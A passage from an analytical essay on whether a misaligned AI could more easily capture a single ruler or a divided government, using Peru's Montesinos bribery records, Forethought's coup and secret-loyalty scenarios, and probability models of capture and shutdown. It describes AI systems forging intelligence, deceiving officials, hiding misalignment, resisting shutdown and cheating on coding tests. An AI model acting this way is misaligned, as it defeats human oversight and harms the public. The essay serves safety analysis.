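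That depends on the ruler already having most of what he wants. The president in the model can take as much money as he wants, and nobody is trying to overthrow him. Real dictators may be rich and still fear their own generals. An AI that could reliably protect such a dictator from a coup could offer him something his money has not bought.

The model also assumes that the president shares his voters' aims. Acemoglu and colleagues point out that if politicians cared only about money, the poor would never want to remove the checks.

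### Voters who gave up their checks

Acemoglu and colleagues support the model with examples from three countries where voters had seen presidents promise to help the poor and then change course. In Ecuador, Abdalá Bucaram won the 1996 election on such promises, cut public spending instead, and lost office within a year after street protests. Two more presidents lost office in 2000 and 2005, the second after abandoning a left-wing programme.

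Rafael Correa, who won Ecuador's presidency in 2006, told his supporters, "We won the elections, but not power." He said power belonged to the banks, the old parties and the media connected to the banks. In a speech to Congress in March 2007, he said his government was not for sale and mocked opponents who were still looking for the man with the bag of bribe money. In 2008, 64 percent of voters approved a constitution that let him run for re-election and dissolve the legislature once per term. It also took away some of the legislature's power over appointments.

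Venezuelans had a similar experience with Carlos Andrés Pérez, who introduced free-market reforms after campaigning on a completely different platform. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, and a year later 72 percent of voters backed a constitution that abolished one house of the legislature and gave the president more power over the economy. In 2004 a new law enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 judges to 32. Five judges resigned in protest, leaving Chávez 17 seats to fill.

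In Bolivia, protesters forced out a president in 2003, and Evo Morales won the election two years later. Sixty-one percent of voters approved his new constitution in January 2009. The share of Bolivians who told pollsters they were satisfied with their democracy rose from 24 percent in 2005 to 50 percent in 2009, while checks on the president weakened.

None of this proves that anyone bribed the presidents who broke their promises. Acemoglu and colleagues admit that their evidence does not establish the mechanism, and that the three leaders never explicitly argued that checks make presidents cheaper to buy. Correa, Chávez and Morales also stood to gain from the powers they were asking for. The cases show more clearly that voters who believe someone has bought their institutions may hand authority to one person, much as Swedish disgust with bought parties helped a king gain absolute power.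 An AI that corrupted a legislature, or merely convinced the public that somebody had, could then face a single ruler instead.

### What Montesinos paid in Peru

Peru's president, Alberto Fujimori, closed Congress in 1992. His supporters then wrote a constitution that strengthened the presidency and weakened the legislature and the courts, and voters approved it in a referendum. Later in the decade his intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, began bribing the people who could still check the president's power, and he kept unusually good records of the bribes.

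Montesinos made people sign receipts for their bribes and filmed many of the meetings. The tapes protected him, because anyone who turned against him would also expose their own crime. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses the receipts, the tapes and later testimony to work out what he paid between 1998 and 2000, when his main goal was to get Fujimori a third term.

Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000, ten short of a majority. Montesinos paid twelve opposition members to change parties and five more to stay in their parties and act as informants. Most of them received between $5,000 and $20,000 a month, when a member's official pay was around $4,500 plus about the same for expenses. One, whom he found difficult to negotiate with, held out for $50,000. In total, Montesinos paid less than $300,000 a month for the majority.

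Judges were cheaper to bribe. Most of those on the higher courts received $5,000 to $10,000 a month, and three of the five Supreme Court judges were enough to decide a case. McMillan and Zoido put the total at about $250,000 a month, but this is partly a guess. The receipts add up to about $100,000, and they assumed that other judges in the network, for whom they had no figures, received similar payments.

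Montesinos paid television channels more than $3 million a month. Channel 4, which had the most viewers, got $1.5 million of that. Channel 2 got $500,000 and in return let him review the news each day before it aired. He paid only slightly more than Channel 2's share for a majority in Congress and the help of the courts combined.

McMillan and Zoido explain the difference partly by what each person Montesinos bribed could do alone. Congress and the Supreme Court decide by majority, so he didn't need to bribe the honest members. He bought a few spare votes in Congress so that no single member could use a deciding vote to demand more. But one honest television channel could have exposed him to millions of people, so he needed to control every channel with a large audience. The owners were also richer than the judges, and a few thousand dollars a month might not have swayed them.

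The institutions were far from independent. By 1997 Fujimori had moved 73 percent of the judiciary into provisional posts, where the government could dismiss them. Judges on the elections board then allowed him to run for a third term despite the constitution. When the owner of Channel 2, Baruch Ivcher, broadcast investigations of the intelligence service, the government stripped him of his citizenship and a friendly judge gave control of the channel to cooperative shareholders. Once Montesinos controlled the main channels, an honest judge who wanted to expose the others had few ways to reach the public. Each capture made the next one easier, contrary to what Madison expected.

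### The tape on Channel N

On 14 September 2000, an opposition congressman, Fernando Olivera, played one of the tapes at a press conference in a Lima hotel. It showed Montesinos paying another congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 a month to change sides. Nobody knows how the tape got out of Montesinos's office. Montesinos ordered the television owners to play the story down and told Fujimori to be patient, since they had the press under control.

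Channel N, a small cable station that Montesinos had not bribed, aired the tape first. It belonged to *El Comercio*, a newspaper whose owners cared a great deal about its reputation. Montesinos may have tried to buy the station and failed, or he may have thought it was harmless because most Peruvians could not afford the subscription and it had only tens of thousands of viewers. He had once dismissed *El Comercio* because it printed just 80,000 copies.

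Channel N showed the tape repeatedly. The channels Montesinos had paid then began to show it too, despite his threats, perhaps because too many people had already heard about it. Kouri went on television and said the money was a personal loan, which probably spread the story further. The government collapsed, and Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax. Police arrested Montesinos in Venezuela, and more than 1,400 Peruvians faced criminal charges for their part in his network.

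### Whether Peru is a case of many officials or of one

Peru shows that officials with real constitutional powers can be bribed very cheaply. It is weaker evidence about an attacker who starts outside the government, because Montesinos paid the bribes with state money. According to McMillan and Zoido, the intelligence budget grew at least fiftyfold during the 1990s, and Congress did not supervise it. The interior and defence ministries also passed him cash. His bookkeeper said that by 2000 his service was receiving $8 million to $9 million a month.

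He could also offer favours that cost him nothing, such as helpful court rulings, tax settlements and promotions. And he could punish people who refused. Ivcher later said he had turned down $19 million six months before he lost his citizenship.

Montesinos had all this because of his position beside one man. Fujimori was a political novice with no real party, and Montesinos connected him to the army. Biographers report that Montesinos liked to boast that the president did nothing without his knowledge. He may have been exaggerating, but he had tapes that could destroy Fujimori, a kind of hold that Sejanus never had over Tiberius. When a panicking Fujimori threatened to dismiss him after the Kouri broadcast, Montesinos replied that he could "set the prairie on fire".

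So the case fits Harari's argument about the hub at least as well as it fits Hamilton's. An adviser gained a hold over a president, then used the president's money and police to corrupt other people. In a state with automated enforcers and no Congress, he could have stopped once he had that hold. Because authority was divided, he also had to corrupt Congress, the judges and television, which cost roughly $3.5 million a month. To do this he had to involve hundreds of people and keep the records that helped convict them.

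An AI advising a government might end up in a similar position. It could have access to budgets, personnel files and surveillance, and if it also handled permits or tax disputes, it could grant favours without moving any money. An AI without such a post would need another way to bribe officials, and Peru offers little evidence about how successful it would be.

### Rulers whom nobody has to bribe

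Hamilton's comparison of kings and deputies covers only bargains. His king is hard to buy because he has so much to lose, but an AI could deceive him instead. The more he values his throne, the more a forged report that three generals are plotting against him will frighten him, and the more willing he may be to transfer control of the drones. The same stake gives him a reason to check the report carefully, but that helps only if he still has sources of information that the AI does not control.

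The model of Acemoglu and colleagues has the same limit. It calculates what a president would accept in return for adopting a policy he dislikes, assuming he understands the policy. A president who believes the drone order is a routine reorganisation will sign it without being paid, whether or not he is rich.

An AI could also deceive legislators and judges without paying them, or exploit quarrels they already have. The Polish commanders who helped defeat the Vienna treaty were angry about losing their own powers, and the Russian and Prussian envoys had only to encourage them. A misaligned AI might similarly use an existing dispute between a defence ministry and a parliamentary committee over who should control the drones.

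## The case that the AI systems are the target, whoever governs

Madison and Hamilton disagreed about whether a president or an assembly was easier to bribe, but both assumed that an attacker needs somebody's consent. That was reasonable when every order needed people to carry it out. In the drone example, software flies the drones, and if it is misaligned, it may be able to take control of them without anyone's consent. It would then make little difference whether the law gave the decision to one ruler or to a ministry, a court and a parliament.

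Anyone who accepts this argument will ask which AI systems a state depends on and whether those systems do what their owners believe they do, rather than how many officials hold power. If all the officials in a divided government take advice from the same AI, their judgments may also be less independent than the constitutional division of power suggests.

### How a ruler could win a coup and then lose the country

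Forethought describes a scenario in which AI systems take power without anyone having to capture the ruler. A head of state or a general wants to seize power and has AI systems that appear loyal to him but are deceptively misaligned, meaning they pursue their own goals while behaving as though they shared his. Their developers tried to give them the right goals, failed, and never noticed. He orders a coup, and the systems carry it out. After he has ruled for a while, they take power for themselves.

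Forethought writes that such a coup "might well temporarily succeed". The misalignment has to stay hidden until then, because few people would stage a coup with obviously disloyal soldiers.

The AI in this story has far less to do than the one in Harari's, which has to find a paranoid ruler's weak point and invent plots against him. Here the coup leader already wants to seize power, and he removes the judges, officers and legislators who might later have stopped the AI. Forethought expects that he could then replace even his closest human allies with machines, so there may be no people left to help him when the systems turn on him.

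This process could start in an established democracy, but it still involves a stage of one-man rule. If a court prevents the coup, or enough human soldiers refuse to join it, the AI no longer benefits from the ruler's ambition and has to act against the whole state on its own.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the freedom to choose and change goals; a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting; enough capacity to overcome obstacles; and subordinate parts whose goals fit the main goal. A ruler with an army of drones has plenty of capacity, but if the drones have other goals, he cannot rely on them, however obedient they have been so far. If AI systems also do his sensing by compiling his reports, he may learn of those other goals later than anyone else.

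Chin and colleagues add that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. A fleet of drones that malfunctioned in a crisis might leave a ruler helpless, but that would not be a takeover.

The sequence also requires enforcers that work without people. Most of the robots now fighting in Ukraine would be of little use, because a misaligned AI would still need their human operators.

### Secret loyalties

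A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve someone other than its apparent master. Somebody usually creates it on purpose, whereas deceptive misalignment arises by accident. Forethought thinks the head of a leading AI company is best placed to create one, though a government official, a senior employee or a foreign state might also try.

In one of its fictional scenarios, set in 2030, the US government has put its most advanced AI work into a single project led by Dr. Nathan Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. These systems make every later system secretly loyal to him too, including those that run the army's drones and tanks. The military tests them rigorously and finds nothing, because no outside body knows as much about AI as the project does. When the president tries to escalate a conflict abroad, robots surround the White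 House and Reeves declares himself head of state. Nobody had bribed the president, Congress or the generals, and they had kept all their legal powers until that day.

In this scenario Harari's hub lies outside the government. An AI that wanted to control the country would do best to influence Reeves, who holds no elected office, and the size of Congress would not matter. The AI might not need Reeves either, because if AI systems do the research that produces their successors, a misaligned one could in principle make those successors loyal to itself. The problem would then have begun in a company's laboratory, several generations before the finished drones, and a defence ministry that examined only the drones would be checking too late a stage.

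The evidence that this could happen is still thin. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide a goal until they have a chance to act on it, but only as demonstrations. Forethought conceded in April 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that putting a secret loyalty into a prominent model would have taken so much technical work that somebody would probably have noticed. Forethought expects this protection to weaken as AI takes over research from people. Detection may improve too, and Forethought wants independent auditors to have full access to each model's internal workings and training data.

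### Copies that share a flaw

Bribing one colonel does not corrupt the others, but AI soldiers that run on the same model are copies of one another. A false order that deceives one will probably deceive the rest, and if the model has a secret loyalty, so does every soldier that runs on it.

The software around the model can have the same weakness. Forethought worries that one company's AI might design most of a country's military systems and, in a rush, reuse the same techniques and code in many of them. A few security holes could then expose most of the force at once. In another of its scenarios, a legislature opposes a president's plans, and he hacks into his own army's robots, disabling some and using the rest to impose martial law. Once he has captured the command system, he no longer needs the legislature's agreement.

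Copies do not always act alike, since their behaviour also depends on their instructions and on what they see other agents do. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) gave AI agents programming problems, each with one faulty test. Agents could honestly report the fault or submit correct code that failed the test. They could also cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which the instructions forbade. Only 7 percent of agents working alone cheated.

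Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a file listing what each member had submitted and whether it was accepted. In the first round 133 of 408 agents cheated, about 33 percent, although the file was still empty, so they had nobody to imitate. Vaid traced the difference to one sentence telling the teams that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Whoever wrote the instructions for a large AI workforce could evidently change the behaviour of much of it by accident.

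Madison expected the honest members of an assembly to keep it faithful when a few were corrupt, but Vaid found that cheating on a programming test can spread from one AI agent to others. Such cheating is still very different from joining a coup.

### How governments use AI advice

Suppose a minister, a judge and the chair of a parliamentary committee each ask an AI whether the drone order is sensible. If they use the same model, an attacker who controls it can influence all three. They may all approve the order based on the same opinion.

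The National's *Sheikh Mohammed announces AI system to become advisory UAE Cabinet member* (2025) reported that, from January 2026, a National Artificial Intelligence System would advise the Cabinet of the United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven hereditary monarchies. Abu Dhabi Media Office's *National Artificial Intelligence System* describes the system as an advisory member of all federal, ministerial and government company boards.

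In April 2026 the government gave itself two years to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI, meaning systems that can carry out a series of tasks without human intervention. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the state will judge ministers partly on how quickly they make the change. A minister who wanted to go slowly and check the systems' work would risk a bad review.

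The Cabinet launched another system, the Cabinet AI Advisor, in September. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting, outlines three priorities for government* reports that 32 specialised AI advisers analyse proposed policies and laws, estimate their effects and make recommendations. The system also follows up on how ministries carry out decisions. At the same meeting the Cabinet approved an AI-supported process for issuing its decisions. Later that month Abu Dhabi's Executive Council held its first meeting with an agentic AI platform, and The National's *Sheikh Khaled chairs first Abu Dhabi Executive Council meeting* (2026) reported that AI tools "shaped discussion on key public programmes".

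None of this shows that ministers do whatever the AI recommends. The announcement of the 32 advisers does not name the models behind them, so they could be anything from 32 separate systems to one model with 32 sets of instructions. The number of models matters less for capture than the fact that one system both recommends decisions and follows up on them. A ruler who came to depend on that system would learn the results of its advice from the system itself.

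Officials in countries with divided authority also use AI, usually with less publicity. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies how algorithms affect society, looked at Germany, Switzerland and Britain in *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* It relied on published documents, freedom of information requests and small tests of AI models, so its findings are examples and don't show how common each practice is.

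Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper Die Zeit that he often spends one or two hours a day with chatbots, especially Claude, to structure his thoughts. He dictates an idea and asks for two or three more, usually going back and forth four or five times. But when AlgorithmWatch asked for his official prompts, his ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his role as minister. If governments keep records this way, an investigator looking into a suspicious decision might never learn that an AI helped shape it.

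Chancellor Friedrich Merz has said he tried an AI tool on a pension bill and found it astonishing, including the specific wording it offered. Switzerland has an internal chatbot, GovGPT, that runs on a model from Meta.

Redbox was a chatbot for British civil servants that used models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In summer 2025 it had more than 6,000 users, who sent 30,000 messages a week, according to government figures. That is about five messages each, too few to amount to handing over the government. By October officials were closing it down, partly because many departments could now use Microsoft's Copilot for free. The Cabinet Office moved towards Google's Gemini, and the Ministry of Justice arranged ChatGPT accounts for 2,500 staff.

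AlgorithmWatch also tested how the same model responds when different politicians ask for help. In one test, a policy analyst asked it to draft replies to two politicians' offices, which had both emailed to ask what the evidence on AI regulation most strongly supported. The model wrote to the office of a Social Democrat who favoured strong rules that the evidence supported strong rules, and to Merz's office, which was worried about the burden on business, that the evidence supported caution. Both drafts expressed medium confidence. The model's answer did not shift this way in every test, and sometimes the model pointed out that the request assumed its own answer.

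That complicates the claim that officials who share a model will come to think alike. A model that tells people what they want to hear may leave them as divided as before. A misaligned AI would have the harder task of getting people who disagree to make the same decision, which AlgorithmWatch did not test.

In a more troubling test, AlgorithmWatch asked a model to rate an argument in favour of nuclear power on a scale from 0 to 1. The argument scored 0.78 when it was attributed to a university research institute and 0.58 when the identical words were attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which normally opposes nuclear power. The model treated the foundation as less credible because it was speaking out of character. Many people would draw the opposite conclusion, reasoning that an argument must be good if it has persuaded an opponent. If a general who had always championed the drones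 warned against the AI that was about to manage them, an assistant with this habit might tell every minister and legislator who used it to take the warning less seriously.

### Whether rival models give independent advice

Officials could try to avoid this by using models from different companies, but there are few to choose from. Forethought noted in April 2025 that only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever ranked first on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. The same three companies make the strongest public models in late 2026.

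Forethought expects the number of leading developers to fall. Training costs keep rising, a company whose AI can do AI research might pull away from its competitors, and a government might merge the leading projects for national security. Even if several companies remain, most customers may choose the same one. In one scenario, a military can choose among several AI advisers, but most of its personnel use the best one. A group of officers hacks into it and has it tell everyone at once that a coup has broad support and has already succeeded, and hardly anyone resists.

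Models from different companies also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models that both got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer. With four options, two models that erred at random would agree a third of the time. Agreement was substantially higher among accurate models and among models that shared a developer or base architecture. Buying from two companies should therefore help a little, but governments are likely to prefer the most accurate models, which are also the most alike in their mistakes.

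*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts that GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini made on 568 questions, and concluded that the three models amount to "a single oracle with noise". The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together exactly. The usual figure for people forecasting in a crowd is between 0.1 and 0.3. Leaving out questions whose answers might have appeared in the training data barely changed the models' correlation.

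That may be a little strong. Some overlap in errors is unavoidable, because a surprising event throws off everyone's forecasts. Two forecasters who answered "50 percent" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without having influenced each other. The human figure also comes from earlier research, so it is only a rough guide to how people would have done on these 568 questions.

Models can differ more on other kinds of task. *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025) tested five models on 500 everyday calculation problems and compared which problems each model got right. The correlations between Gemini 2.5 Flash and most of the others were only about 0.38 to 0.54.

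This research is all about mistakes, and models that make the same mistakes don't necessarily have the same goals. Three models could all overestimate next year's oil price even if not all of them would help an AI take over the drones. Shared mistakes would matter most if a misaligned AI forged a report accusing three generals of plotting, because a forgery that fooled one official's assistant might fool the others' too. How much this changes the odds of capture depends on how many officials have to agree.

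### An AI that no government could stop

A broader argument is that a sufficiently capable AI would not need a government post to take power. Suppose a defence research agency builds the first superintelligence, an AI far better than the best people at almost everything, and the agency's director decides to keep it. The president sends troops to seize the data centres, and the AI defeats them. Congress passes a law ordering the director to give up the AI, and he ignores it. He is now a dictator if the AI obeys him, but a misaligned AI would soon take power for itself.

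A superintelligence might also get its way without force. It could persuade voters and officials to choose whatever it wanted while breaking no law, so that elections and court cases went on as before and no longer decided anything. (Experiments on persuasion have tested much weaker systems, mostly on ordinary people.)

One reply is that the government would foresee the superintelligence and take control of it in time, or that the agency would hand it over. J. Robert Oppenheimer, for example, led the laboratory that built the atomic bomb and made no attempt to rule the United States. But Oppenheimer had no air force of his own, and the bomb, unlike a superintelligence, could not plan a coup for him. The reply also depends on the good character of the people involved, which would help little if the AI itself were misaligned.

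A better reply is that there may be several superintelligences, made by different companies, that could expose each other's manipulation and resist each other's attacks. Whether this would prevent a takeover depends partly on how fast AI improves. If rival systems remain similarly capable, none may be able to defeat the rest, but if one can improve itself quickly, a lead of a few months might be enough for it to defeat the others.

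It may also be harder to persuade the public to support an arbitrary aim than one it would approve of after careful thought. For example, voters might accept an AI's advice on cancer screening but balk at giving it control of the army.

Developers could also train a superintelligence to defend elections and civil liberties and to refuse any order to attack them. A law could require developers to do this and to open their training to inspection, if it passed before they were powerful enough to ignore it. People would then be trusting the training instead of the ruler, and the training could have failed without anyone noticing, which is the possibility called deceptive misalignment.

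*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their governments without a superintelligence or a plot. Kulveit and colleagues think states have served their citizens partly because they needed their labor. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted, and AI might also give it more power over what they believed and did. A parliament could keep all its vetoes but use them less and less on the public's behalf. Unlike takeover, this would not require any AI to seek power. Kulveit and colleagues write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

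A state's form of government would not matter against an AI that could defeat any state, but governments will probably have to decide what to do with weaker systems first. A system that could not beat an army might still be good enough to run part of one, and then it would matter a good deal whether one person could put it in charge or a committee could insist on another year of tests.

### Several suppliers, separate commands and obedience to the law

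People who want to defend governments against AI takeover have an answer to much of this. Forethought, which sets out the main parts of that answer, wants states to buy military AI from several independent suppliers, divide command of autonomous weapons among many people, and use AI that puts the law above any one leader.

Buying from several suppliers should keep a hidden flaw or loyalty in one company's products from affecting enough weapons for a coup, but only if each supplier's share is small. If a country divided its drones equally among three suppliers, one bad model would still run a third of them, and past coups have succeeded with much less than a third of an army. Separate manufacturers might still use the same AI to design and pilot their drones, so Forethought wants separate AI projects to do this work. Systems from one project could also monitor those from another.

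This works best against deliberate sabotage. If the head of one company plants a secret loyalty in its model, there is no reason to expect a rival's model to share it. The approach is less reliable against accidental misalignment, because companies that train their models in similar ways might produce similar failures.

Dividing command of autonomous weapons puts people back between a leader and the weapons. In one version, junior officers would each control a small group of weapons, and a general could use a large force only by giving orders through them. An AI that had captured the ruler would again face officers who might question a change in who controlled the drones. But if the AI inside the drones were misaligned, it could ignore the officers too. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that fully autonomous weapons should never fire on a country's own citizens, and that only human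 soldiers should deal with an uprising at home.

Training AI to obey the law is difficult when people dispute what the law is. In a constitutional crisis, the president and the highest court may each say that the other is acting illegally. Forethought considers training AI to follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, but this would give those people far too much power. Training it to defer to a court or committee would let that body stage a coup of its own. If the AI used its own judgment, it might act on a loophole that nobody had foreseen. The best Forethought can recommend is to test systems on an enormous range of difficult cases before using them.

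A deceptively misaligned AI might pass those tests, since it would behave like a law-abiding one until it had a reason to stop. Law-following AI protects against a ruler who turns bad or is captured only if the AI is honest, so the other two safeguards have to protect against a dishonest one.

### Who would adopt these safeguards

A single ruler would probably accept several AI suppliers, for the same reason that dictators have often kept rival secret services. The Emirati government, for example, announced on 27 November 2026 the first 17 partners, Emirati and foreign, in a programme that gives its departments access to AI models and platforms. Gokulan, in *UAE's next AI leap*, reports that the programme will also let departments share AI tools to save money and move faster. But the article describes a search for expertise and speed, and doesn't mention using one partner's AI to check another's.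 Sharing tools could also spread a flaw in one partner's AI to many departments.

Dividing command would suit a ruler as long as all the commanders reported to him, because each would find it harder to overthrow him. But an AI that controlled him could still give orders to them all. He would be much less willing to let a court or a group of officers block his orders, because that would end his sole rule.

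He would have the same objection to an AI that put the law above him. He might still want one that refused unlawful orders from his generals, or from somebody who had forged his signature. But where the ruler can make law by decree, a law-abiding AI gives little protection against an AI that has captured him. The AI that captured him would need him to sign one document to change the law and another to transfer the drones.

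Divided governments have adopted these safeguards only in part. Britain uses AI from several companies, but price and convenience strongly influenced that choice, as the end of Redbox shows. If every official in a department uses the same assistant, it helps little that another department uses a different one. Germany's federal guidelines are meant to reduce dependence on American companies, which is a different aim from ensuring that officials get independent advice.

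The guidelines AlgorithmWatch reviewed warn mostly about factual errors and discrimination. They tell officials to keep a human involved but don't explain what that person should look for. An official who checks one answer carefully still cannot tell whether the whole ministry is getting the same slanted advice. To find out, someone would have to compare answers across many users, as AlgorithmWatch recommends.

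The United States is moving in the other direction on military command with its planned Autonomous Warfare Command, although human officers would still run it. The Senate's draft rules for autonomous weapons leave it to people to decide what is lawful.

Even so, if a divided government does adopt such safeguards, they are harder to remove. Forethought points out that a government cannot rewrite its contracts with AI companies on its own, and that legislators or companies who would lose influence have reason to resist a leader who tries to remove the protections. A ruler whom nobody can block could cancel them by the same kind of order that created them, and an AI he trusted could suggest that he do so.

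## How the number of officials and the decision rule change the odds

Madison expected an assembly to be safer than a president because a briber would have to corrupt more people. Hamilton replied that someone who only wants to block a decision may need to corrupt just a few members. Elementary probability shows when each man is right.

Suppose the AI is again trying to get the drone order. Let *p* be the chance that it captures any one decision-maker it approaches, by whatever method. Nobody has measured *p* for presidents or legislators, so every value here is illustrative. Assume at first that a ruler and an official are equally easy to capture, and that capturing one official doesn't change the chance of capturing another.

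### When a majority is safer than one ruler

If *p* is 0.2, the AI gets the order from a single ruler with a chance of 20 percent. Now suppose that a council of nine decides by majority, so the AI needs at least five of them. The chance that it captures exactly *k* officials out of *n* is

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*ᵏ × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*. There are 126 ways to choose five officials from nine. The chance that a particular five give in while the other four hold out is 0.2⁵ × 0.8⁴, or about 0.00013, which makes 1.7 percent for all 126 combinations. Adding the chances of capturing six, seven, eight or nine brings the total to about 2 percent, a tenth of the ruler's figure.

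If the order needs the consent of a ministry, a court and a legislature, and the AI has an independent 20 percent chance of persuading each, the chance that all three agree is 0.2³, or 0.8 percent.

But if *p* is 0.6, the council is easier to capture than the ruler, because the AI has a 60 percent chance of capturing the ruler and about a 73 percent chance of capturing a majority of the nine council members.

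A theorem about juries, published by the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, explains the reversal. According to *Jury Theorems* (2021), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the theorem assumes that jurors are independent and that each has the same better-than-even chance of reaching the right verdict. Under these assumptions, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger jury, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. Similarly, the more often you toss a coin weighted towards heads, the more likely it is that most tosses land heads.

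An official who resists the AI is like a juror who gets the verdict right. If the AI has an independent chance *p* of capturing each official, adding officials makes a majority-rule council safer when *p* is below one half and more vulnerable when *p* is above it. At *p* = 0.6, the AI would have about a 98 percent chance of capturing a majority of 99 officials.

Hamilton would object that deputies are easier to capture than kings, so an official's *p* should be higher than a ruler's. But if the ruler's *p* is 0.2, each official's *p* has to reach about 0.37 before capturing a majority of nine is as likely as capturing the ruler. His objection therefore favors a single ruler only if officials are nearly twice as easy to capture, at least when everyone is fairly hard to capture.

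### What a veto costs

Suppose the AI already manages the drones and the state wants to shut it down. If all nine officials must consent to the shutdown, the AI needs to capture only one of them to block it. The chance that all nine resist capture is 0.8⁹, or about 13 percent, so the AI has about an 87 percent chance of avoiding shutdown, even though its chance of capturing any given official is only 20 percent.

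The same calculation works for other rules. In each row below, the people who approve the order would also have to approve a shutdown.

| Who must agree | AI gets its order, *p* = 0.2 | AI gets its order, *p* = 0.6 | AI blocks a shutdown, *p* = 0.2 | AI blocks a shutdown, *p* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% |
| Five of nine | 2% | 73% | 2% | 73% |
| Seven of nine | 0.03% | 23% | 26% | 97% |
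| All of three bodies | 0.8% | 22% | 49% | 94% |
| All nine | under 0.001% | 1% | 87% | over 99.9% |

Requiring more officials to consent protects well against a bad order, even when *p* is high, but does little to prevent obstruction. A state could address this by using different rules for different acts. It could require broad agreement before giving an AI control of weapons and let any one of the nine officials revoke it. The AI would then have to capture all nine to keep control, which at *p* = 0.2 has a chance of about one in two million.

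Letting any one official switch a system off also creates risks. If nine officials each have an independent 5 percent chance of doing so by mistake in a given year, the chance that at least one will is 37 percent. The AI might also benefit from having something switched off, such as the system that monitors it, and it would need to capture only one official to do that. The rule suits systems that a state can manage without for a few days.

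### When one adviser reaches all nine

These figures depend heavily on the officials being independent, which they may not be if they consult the same AI model. Suppose all nine trust the same adviser, there is a 10 percent chance that somebody has compromised it, and a compromised adviser sways them all. If the adviser is not compromised, the officials are independent, as before. At *p* = 0.2, the AI's chance of getting a majority rises from about 2 percent to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02, or about 12 percent. Enlarging the council hardly helps, because the 10 percent chance of a compromised adviser does not depend on the number of members.

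If a ruler trusted the same adviser, his chance of falling would rise from 20 percent to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 28 percent. The council is still safer, but its advantage shrinks from a factor of ten to a little more than two.

Officials can also make the same mistake without sharing an adviser or speaking to one another. *Jury Theorems* lists common causes that make votes go the same way, including shared evidence, a shared language and method, and noise or heat in the room. A secret ballot does not remove these causes, because misleading evidence still misleads everyone who sees it.

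Suppose an AI produces forged intelligence reports of uneven quality. Seven in eight are poor and have a 10 percent chance of convincing any given official, while the eighth is excellent and has a 90 percent chance. An official's average chance of being fooled is still 20 percent. But an excellent forgery almost always convinces a majority of the council, so the AI has about a 13 percent chance of capturing the council. An AI that could tell which of its forgeries were excellent would send only those.

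Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, call the independence of voters "notoriously violated" and prove a more modest theorem without it. Large groups do better than small ones, but a group of any size can still be wrong. This is roughly Madison's position without the overconfidence. The result depends on people judging well more often than badly across the questions they face, which is less safe to assume when an opponent picks the questions. In jury theorems, misleading evidence arises by chance, but an AI could create it deliberately.

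Dependence between officials can also lower the attacker's chance of success. If *p* is 0.6 and either all nine officials are captured or none are, the chance of capturing the council is 60 percent, the same as for one ruler. If the officials were independent, it would be 73 percent.

### Getting caught, and trying again

Madison also thought that corrupt legislators would find it risky to organise. If each approach to an official has a 10 percent chance of being exposed, an AI that approaches nine officials has about a 61 percent chance (1 − 0.9⁹) of being exposed at least once, compared with 10 percent for an AI that approaches only one ruler.

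If a single exposure ends the attempt, the risk of exposure can outweigh Condorcet's reversal. At *p* = 0.6, the AI has a 54 percent chance (0.6 × 0.9) of capturing the ruler without being exposed. Its chance with the council is about 28 percent (0.73 × 0.39), because it must capture enough officials without any of them exposing it. Approaching the officials one at a time and stopping once it had five would raise that only to about 35 percent. These figures assume that whoever learns of the approach is able and willing to act on it.

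An AI that fails without being noticed can try again. If each attempt to capture a ruler has a 5 percent chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of twenty succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. An AI that briefs a ruler every morning could make twenty attempts in less than three weeks. The real figure could be lower, because a ruler who rejects one scheme may reject the next for the same reason, or start to doubt his briefings.

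If nobody notices the attempts, repetition is even more dangerous for a council than for a single ruler. Twenty attempts on each of the nine officials would give the AI a 64 percent chance of capturing any one of them. Because that is above one half, its chance of capturing a majority is higher than its chance of capturing the ruler, at about 81 percent. But the AI might need as many as 180 approaches. Even if each had only a 1 percent chance of exposure, there would be an 84 percent chance that at least one was exposed, compared with 18 percent for twenty approaches to a ruler. The number of attempts an AI can risk therefore depends on how often people notice its failures.

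### Buying votes when somebody else is bidding

So far *p* has been a fixed number, which assumes that each official's resistance doesn't depend on the rest of the council. But when an AI bargains for votes, what it must offer an official depends on how the others are likely to vote and on whether anyone else is making offers.

*Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) studies two vote buyers who want opposite results. One makes offers first, and the other sees them and gets a last chance to break up the majority. The paper shows that the first buyer can often spend less by buying more votes than the rule requires.

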